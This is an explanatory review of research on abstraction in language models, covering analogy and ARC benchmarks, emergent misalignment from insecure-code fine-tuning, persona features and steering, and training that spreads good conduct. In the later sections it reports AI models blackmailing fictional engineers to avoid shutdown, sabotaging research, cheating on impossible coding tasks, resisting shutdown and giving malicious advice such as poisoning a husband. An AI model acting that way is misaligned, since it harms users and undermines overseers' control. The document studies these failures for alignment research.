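The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen goes further in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, arguing that strict symbol manipulation isn't an innate part of human thought. People invented notations because they are bad at formal reasoning and good at recognising patterns, and writing an equation down turns a hard inference into a series of easy ones. With effort, people learn to do some of the steps in their heads, though never perfectly. On this view, language models are getting abstract structure the same way people do, by borrowing it from external symbols.

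He supports this by pointing out how often people fail. After he and his colleagues taught adults some basic group theory through examples, the adults scored close to chance on formal questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish faulty proofs. He also cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a DeepMind system that reasoned in a strict formal language reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold in 2025. That comparison is weak evidence because the systems were a year apart and differed in many other ways.

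Lampinen's account fits algebra and formal logic better than simpler rules. In Marcus's study, seven-month-old infants distinguished ABA patterns from ABB patterns before they could read, write or say much. Baboons and crows learned to match relations without symbolic tokens. Some abstract structure evidently forms without an existing system of symbols, though evolution may have given these learners a head start that a network that starts with random weights lacks.

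There is still little good evidence from networks on this question. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. A person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, a tiny fraction of what a large model needs. But the child-scale networks differ from large models in both the amount and the source of their training data, so either could explain their weak symbolic abilities.

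A better experiment would separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its variety. Researchers could train networks of the same design and size on equal amounts of four kinds of data: varied text, repetitive text, varied video of objects moving and colliding, and repetitive video of the same kind, with no language in either video set. They would then freeze the weights, train input vectors for a set of arbitrary new tokens in each network, and measure its accuracy and flip rate on ABA and ABB sequences made of other new tokens. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how much of the performance could come from the new vectors alone. If variety is enough to produce abstract structure, both networks trained on varied data should do well. If the structure has to come from symbols in the data, neither video network should do better than the random one.

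## Does transfer survive when the surface changes?

A small transformer can complete new ABA and ABB sequences almost perfectly and still fail when familiar tokens swap roles. Researchers can test large models for the same weakness, without retraining them, by changing a problem's appearance while keeping its abstract structure. If a model relies on that structure, its performance should change little. Today's models solve far harder puzzles than 2023 models did, but their scores can still depend on how a puzzle is written. Some of their right answers also come from rules that the puzzle's designers didn't intend.

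*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on two early language models, T5 and GPT-2. The models had to translate sentences into a logical notation. They first trained on sentences made from one set of words, then on sentences with the same grammar but entirely different words. The second training set left out the harder constructions. For instance, it nested clauses at most two deep, while the final test nested them up to twelve deep. Including the first stage of training raised T5's accuracy on the test from 18.7 to 71.9 per cent, and GPT-2's from 8.0 to 47.9 per cent.

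To check whether any extra training would help, An and colleagues also tried a first stage that used the same words but reversed the order of the parts in the notation. T5 then scored 16.0 per cent and GPT-2 8.1 per cent, about the same as with no first stage. With the original first stage, the models had evidently carried over the grammar, though even T5 still missed more than a quarter of the test.

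### One analogy in two alphabets

Most tests of large models skip the training and simply ask a question. The best-known dispute is over letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a small, simplified world for studying how people make analogies. For example:

- a b c d becomes a b c e
- i j k l becomes …

Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. Now suppose the alphabet is shuffled, so that it begins with x y l k w and has r q a h v further on, and the problem is:

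- x y l k becomes x y l w
- r q a h becomes …

The rule is the same, and the answer is "r q a v", because v follows h in this alphabet. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer "r q a i", and someone who copies the new letter from the first line will answer "r q a w".

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students analogy problems that used the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and it also did better than people on number puzzles the researchers had invented. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 failed simple variants of the letter problems, including ones with a shuffled alphabet, while people still did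 well.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested this more widely, using 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved and nine made of symbols that aren't letters. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75 per cent of the time, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models got much worse as the alphabets became less familiar. People's advantage was mostly on easy problems. When a problem needed one more step, such as applying the change to a string written backwards, their accuracy fell to 36 per cent, close to GPT-3's 33 per cent.

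Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number puzzles. An original puzzle might have the rows "2 5 6", "5 6 2" and "6 2 …", where the missing number is 5 because every row contains the same three numbers. The researchers either moved the gap to a random place or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Gap moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

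GPT-4 solved the puzzles almost as well with symbols as with digits, so it wasn't relying on familiar numbers. It did much worse when the gap wasn't at the end, although it could locate the gap in all nine positions of a sample puzzle. A gap at the end may be easier for a language model because it only has to continue the text.

### What can a failure mean?

A drop like this has at least three possible explanations. The model may have relied on familiar surface patterns because it never formed the abstraction. It may have formed the abstraction but not used it in its answer. Or the altered test may have required something else that the model does badly. A low score is consistent with all three, so researchers need further evidence, such as whether the model can state the rule or whether removing the extra demand restores its performance.

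Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the shuffled-alphabet problems also require counting, which language models do badly, because a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to look up positions, it did about as well as people. The result was nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet that they created for the study.

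With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example. For instance, if "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share of such errors among people.

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rules, but weaker evidence that counting was the problem. The version with code could write out its reasoning before answering, while the version without code had to give only its answer, so either the code or the written reasoning could explain the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4 reason in writing both with and without code.

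### From letters to coloured grids

The most closely watched tests of abstraction now use coloured grids. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and every cell must be correct. Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, where each digit stands for a colour.

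*ConceptARC*, a simpler set from 2023, groups such puzzles by ideas like "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored far below people on it. This gap has since closed on many similar tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 3.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

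ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with small interactive environments. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the test in the same way. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The difference suggests that many of its failures on the Standard harness came from trouble keeping track of a long interaction, and that it could work out the rules once it had help with that.

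ARC Prize keeps its scored puzzles out of public data sets, so models are unlikely to reach such scores by recalling answers. They must be finding rules from a few examples and applying them to new grids, which many sceptics doubted they could do. But a high score doesn't show which rule a model found, whether it could use the rule in another way, or how much it relied on practice with the format.

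### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied which rules models use in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked three models to solve 480 ConceptARC problems and state the rule behind each answer. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups: "intended" rules use the idea the designer had in mind, "unintended" rules fit the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" rules don't fit the examples. They compared these with rules people had written in an earlier study.

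In one puzzle, colours are represented by arbitrary numbers, and the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: take the least frequent numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. If the row is "3 5 8", both rules give 5. If the same colours were numbered differently and the row became "5 3 8", the middle would be 3, but Claude's rule would still give 5. Claude's rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer on the test, but it depends on how the colours are numbered.

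The table shows how often each solver's grid was correct and what kinds of rule produced the correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
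| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 per cent of its correct grids, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The true gap could be smaller because some human rules were unclear or missing. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be 26 per cent, though that is unlikely. People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits, and a person reading digits might find some of the same shortcuts.

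A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues checked, and more than 90 per cent of the grids they examined matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. But when they ran part of the test three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any particular puzzle.

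If models depend on the digits, changing the digits should lower their scores. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They think the model had overfitted to the usual format during training. The symbols might also split into tokens differently, which would make the grids harder to read. Randomly changing which digit stands for each colour would avoid this problem by keeping the same characters. GPT-5.2 scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than the best models do now, so the result may not apply to them.

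When the models saw pictures, their scores were very low, but they gave an intended rule more often than a correct grid. o3 produced the correct grid for 29 per cent of the problems and an intended rule for 40 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong. In many of these cases, they had apparently found the abstraction but failed to draw the answer, so grid accuracy alone would underestimate them.

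### Using the same rule again

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to apply it to many grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

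If the model had either mastered each puzzle's rule or missed it entirely, it would have solved all ten grids in 63 per cent of the puzzles and none in the rest. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent. The actual results fall in between, as expected if the model often finds a partly correct rule, or finds the right rule but sometimes misapplies it.

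Some of the mistakes probably come from writing out large grids. In Beger and colleagues' earlier study, o3 scored 80 per cent on counting puzzles, which usually need only a short row or column as the answer, and 47 per cent on "clean up" puzzles, which require copying nearly the whole grid. People scored 61 per cent on counting and 89 per cent on clean up. In Mondorf and colleagues' counting puzzles, the solver has to draw the count onto the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B got 33 per cent right. The two tests used different models, but the contrast suggests that accuracy depends on the form of the answer as well as the concept.

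A much smaller network failed for a different reason. Mondorf and colleagues trained it from scratch on the three example pairs from each puzzle, and it got 18 per cent of the test grids right. When they trained it on 24 pairs from each puzzle, it got 77 per cent right, more than any of the language models given three. The network could evidently represent and carry out most of the rules, but three examples were too few for it to learn them.

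Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal vector for one puzzle with its vectors for two others, only one of which required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. By chance, the puzzle with the same operation would be closer half the time. In a middle layer, it was closer 73 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Comparing the puzzles' visual features alone gave 60 per cent. The model therefore groups puzzles partly by the operation they require. But the researchers did not change these vectors, so they can't say whether the model uses this grouping to produce its answers.

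People can also use a rule for more than one purpose. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by asking them to do five things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

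The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Random variation also contributes. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles passed in both runs.

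Beger, Yi and Mitchell tried to separate this variation from real gaps in what a model could do with a rule. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. When they repeated a single test five times, the model failed at least once in 20.2 per cent of trials. When they gave each of the five tests once, it failed at least once in 25.5 per cent. Testing different uses of a rule therefore exposes some additional failures, but most of the failures would have appeared from repetition alone.

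They also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model wrote a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test grid, but the model itself answered another test wrongly, the program gave the same wrong answer only 21 per cent of the time. A low figure is partly expected, because a fully correct program would never give a wrong answer. Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again. It may have found the right rule in one conversation and a different one in another. Researchers could test whether a model fails to use a rule it has by giving it its own program and asking it to judge new pairs.

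The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that Beger, Yi and Mitchell's team made by hand. No model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent of them. The team estimates that these puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so we can't tell from the drop how much training on the public puzzles had helped the models. The team also gave most models little time to reason, and the scores might be higher with more.

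### Right outputs from disordered codes

A network may give the right output every time without having an orderly internal representation, as Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site produced variations on them, over many generations. The researchers trained the other in the conventional way to copy the finished picture.

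The two networks' pictures looked almost identical, so Kumar and colleagues changed the weights one at a time to see what each controlled. In the Picbreeder skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight generally distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a face. They call this kind of representation *fractured*, because the network handles what should be one thing in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others. A fractured network might draw the two halves of a symmetrical face separately, without representing the symmetry.

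This shows that a perfect output doesn't guarantee an orderly code. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models may have the same problem, and that it could limit their ability to generalise and to learn new things. But their own networks are tiny, and each had to draw only one picture, so it gained nothing from representing symmetry in a reusable way. Johnston and Fusi's networks also kept little structure when they learned one task but developed a shared code when they learned many, and language models learn from an enormous variety of text.

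The role-and-filler edits to GPT-OSS usually changed one part of a sentence or calculation and left the rest alone, which is evidence that at least some codes in a large model are orderly. But those edits covered only a few short tasks, and a model could have an orderly code for sentence structure and a disordered one for something else. Mondorf and colleagues suggest pushing a model's vector for one grid puzzle towards the group for a different operation, which could settle whether its code for these puzzles is orderly. If the model uses a single code for "remove" in all kinds of puzzle, the same push should make it start removing objects in each. If it has a separate code for each kind, the push should work in some puzzles and only spoil the answer in others.

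## Do values trained into language models spread along abstract categories?

Language models can apply trained dispositions (their "values"), as well as rules for solving puzzles, in situations that look nothing like their training. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write unsafe computer code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Experiments on the models' internal activity suggest that the training strengthened representations they already had of certain kinds of character. Good conduct can also spread from narrow training, and it seems to spread further when the training includes the reasons for it.

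### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small data set. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and when a prompt complained about a husband, it suggested feeding him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. ("Misalignment" is the usual word for conduct that goes against human values or goals.)

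*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model behaved this way 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent.

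When Betley and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code, the model showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Models trained on only 500 insecure examples showed little misalignment. The broad misalignment also largely disappeared when the answers contained the same insecure code but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

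One possible explanation treats the training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its answers come from a careful author rather than a malicious one. If the malicious author puts a flaw in half of all answers and the careful one in 5 per cent, each flawed answer shifts the odds tenfold towards the malicious author, so three make the odds even. If the user asked for flawed code, both authors would supply it, so the example doesn't change the odds. A malicious author would also give different advice to someone asking about their husband, for example, so the shift affects answers on every subject. Fine-tuning changes a model much more slowly than this calculation implies, since 500 examples had little effect, but it could push in the same direction.

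The malicious answers show a trained disposition, not a learned value.

### Finding the features that changed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned separate copies of the model on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each data set produced broad misalignment. The copy trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

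They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another model's activity into parts that people can interpret. It turns an activity vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and uses that list to rebuild the vector:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to *h* with only a few of the *f*s above zero. Researchers call each part of the sum a *feature*. The activity for a sarcastic recipe might be 5 × cooking + 2 × sarcasm. Researchers choose these names after training, by reading the texts in which each feature is strongest.

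The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. To find the ones responsible for misalignment, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and averaged the strength of every feature.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose average had risen a lot.
3. They steered the original model along each feature's direction to see whether it began to give malicious answers, and steered the fine-tuned models the opposite way to see whether they stopped.
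4. They read the texts that most activated the features with the largest effects.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most effective was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer, so the malicious answers depend at least partly on this feature.

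Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more probable, which reduces the error during fine-tuning, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable.

There seem to be several such characters, so the models didn't simply move along one line from good to evil. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering towards a feature for satire did produce factual errors.

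The misalignment was easy to reverse. After a model had been trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code removed the misalignment almost completely, and the same number of examples of correct health advice left a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent. But the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The health advice mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code, without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

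*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a quick recovery, but attributes much of it to mismatched response lengths in the training data. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in data the researchers had generated for their own recovery experiments, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the OpenAI result.

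### Were the characters already there?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link with misconduct, and 25 of them induced misalignment through steering alone. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which activates most strongly on requests for a chatbot to drop its rules, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent.

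That figure is unusually high. In the other three models, the chosen features averaged between 2 and 5 per cent at their most effective strength, still far above the average of 0.2 per cent or less for randomly chosen features.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, to find out what kind of text might have produced them. They found many stories and descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. The documents were a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't published. Even a strong match doesn't show that such documents created the feature.

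Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned them up and added a suitable prompt to each. But when Gemma 3 was trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote using the documents as inspiration, up to 10.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and few were incoherent. With the same training setting, questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent. This suggests that both the content and the form of the training data matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant. A web page about a villain wouldn't do this very well, because it describes the villain rather than answering a user as the villain would.

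Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity over its words had to come from the description. He collected these differences in four subjects, including code and sport, and found the few directions that captured most of them in each. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random directions. The model therefore encoded recklessness in a partly similar way across subjects.

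He then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. In a separate test, he added them to the original model's activity.

| Model and change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no change | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the shared directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with the same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Original with the shared directions added | up to 45.4% |
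| Original with a random direction added | none |

The directions came from the model before this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created them. But the model had already been through instruction training, so they may not date from pretraining. Removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, perhaps because it could no longer represent a bad character. When Nadaf removed them after fine-tuning instead, misalignment fell by only about a third. The random directions may also have carried less of the model's activity, which would make them a weak comparison. All of these results come from a single model.

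### Other explanations

Broad misalignment could instead be the sum of many small side effects, because any change to the weights that produces bad advice also alters other behaviour. Nadaf found some evidence of this. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers on other subjects more likely relative to aligned ones, but a step on ordinary chat did so more. The effects of insecure code and of the same code with an educational purpose differed by only about 7 per cent of the shift they shared. Nor did the educational purpose reduce the rate of misaligned answers his models wrote, which was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with it and 1.8 to 5.2 per cent without it. He therefore did not reproduce the result of Betley and colleagues' most informative control.

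But small side effects can't easily explain why bad data and harmless data have such different results. Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 1.0 per cent of the time after training on harmless data from four subjects, and 26.9 per cent of the time after training on the same amount of bad data from four subjects. Models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice also changed in nearly the same direction.

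A change of style is harder to separate from a change of character. Six of Wang and colleagues' ten features relate to sarcasm or a similar tone. Nadaf compared his reckless-speaker directions with directions for writing style and found an overlap of 18 per cent, about a hundred times the overlap expected by chance but well below the 51 per cent overlap between subjects. Some mixing is likely, because a character seems to be partly a manner of speaking.

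Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) also proposed that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one. This is compatible with the character account, because strengthening an existing character may take less change than learning to be reckless only about cars. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model o3-mini for wrong answers, without giving it any examples to copy, it became broadly misaligned, which fits both ideas. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the broad effect appears late in fine-tuning, when the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. If the broad solution were easier in every way, it should appear sooner.

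*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning only breaks the restraints that developers added, so the model returns to its defaults. But Quanta Magazine reports that models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became broadly malicious only after it had learned to give bad advice.

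The existing-character account explains more of these results than the competing accounts do. Training on one subject seems to strengthen a category that covers both reckless doctors and reckless programmers, and the model's answers on other subjects change with it. The steering experiments support this better than the educational control does, because the control's result didn't replicate in Nadaf's model.

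The category affects some answers more than others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's activity to measure how far various prompts were from the fine-tuning data. In all twelve settings, answers were less misaligned when the prompts were further from that data. Learned fear similarly weakens as a stimulus becomes less like the one that was first feared.

The effect also doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, and only two became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. Larger models were more susceptible. All four of Vetter and colleagues' models became misaligned, but that study used different training data and a single random seed. Stopping the training early often prevents misalignment, so a model can have a suitable category and still not extend a narrow lesson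 to it.

### When a goal attaches to the wrong feature

A lesson can also fail to spread as intended because the model learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still get past the obstacles, so its skills had transferred, but it pursued the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*.

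Getting the coin and going to the far right earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals. Marcus's network for copying binary numbers had the same problem, because all its training examples ended in 0.

Examples of good conduct can be ambiguous in this way too. If a model learns to prefer a cheap local cheese, it might be learning thrift or loyalty to local producers. Researchers at Anthropic trained copies of a model on different written accounts of its values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each copy extended the values in its account to other subjects, such as art, transport and politics. Copies trained on an account but not on the cheese examples generalised less well. The examples were the same, so the account must have determined which category each copy learned from them.

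### Good conduct from narrow lessons

Good conduct did not spread far enough in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models had learned it almost entirely from chat conversations. In tests where they acted on their own with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct was evidently tied to one character and one kind of setting.

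Newer experiments show wider transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health and rewarded good conduct in them. On 17 of 19 tests outside health, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on one test. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

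The researchers tested the main alternative explanations in a related model that had learned from conversations in many fields. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly, so the conversations alone didn't cause the improvement. The model trained on good conduct refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of alignment tests compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. But where neither model refused, the model trained on good conduct still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

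Training on the health conversations was probably less narrow than training on insecure code. The project's main data set rewards fifteen general traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. If the health conversations rewarded the same traits, the model had to apply honesty to a new subject, which is a smaller generalization than going from writing insecure code to giving advice about poisoning a husband.

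Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used narrower training data and a much smaller model. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not safe. More than 90 per cent of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones with good answers. The harmful requests used to train each copy were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Even in the least successful of these models, the share of harmful responses across many kinds of request fell by about 56 percentage points.

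A model could achieve this just by learning to refuse. To test whether the training also taught a particular ethical outlook, Del Pinal and colleagues had another model write the good answers according to one of four ethical codes, then asked the trained models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on answers from a code based on consequences agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about strict duties, while training on a code based on duty had the opposite effect. The results were less clear for a code based on obedience, and the original model already agreed with statements about virtue. The training therefore seems to have taught the models a particular outlook as well as a habit of refusing, though they may also have learned vocabulary from the answers that appeared in the statements.

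No study here trained one model on equal amounts of good and bad conduct, so it is hard to tell which spreads more easily. Prior training in good conduct may limit the spread of bad conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one of which they had already trained in good conduct. That model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the other's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

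### Does it help to teach the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in their tests. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses, using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

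Another data set worked even better, although it looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice without taking any action. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. Reaching that level with examples that resembled the tests took 28 times as much data. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass these tests.

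The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent, even though the unrevised advice also came from a model told to follow those principles. The rewriting could have improved the decisions as well as the explanations. Researchers could isolate the effect of reasons by keeping every decision the same and comparing sound explanations with irrelevant ones of equal length.

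*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that, in models with about 4 billion weights, behaviour transferred better when training included the reason for it. The behaviours were putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Developers generally don't want models to resist shutdown, so including reasons may also help unwanted behaviour spread.

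## How are abstractions shared between minds and between networks?

Some language models learned to behave better by reading written reasons, even in situations the text didn't describe. People also pass on lessons in words, so the listener can learn without having the speaker's experience. In fear experiments, a single sentence can produce much of the fear that a painful event would. Networks can also teach one another new tasks in English, but copying one network's internal code directly into another works badly. Researchers can often translate between these codes, because separately trained networks, and even separate brains, arrange their representations in similar ways. However, a language model seems able to readily put into words only a small part of what it represents.

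### Learning a danger from a sentence

The woman who told her brother that "a cup at the base means poison" gave him both a category and its value. Psychologists study this kind of learning with a procedure called *instructed fear*. *Individual Differences in Spontaneous Expressive Suppression Predict Amygdala Responses to Fearful Stimuli* describes the usual steps. Experimenters attach an electrode to a person's wrist and find the strongest shock the person can stand. They then say that one to three shocks may come while, for example, a blue square is on the screen, and that none will come with a yellow one. No shock comes with either square, but people still react more strongly to the blue one.

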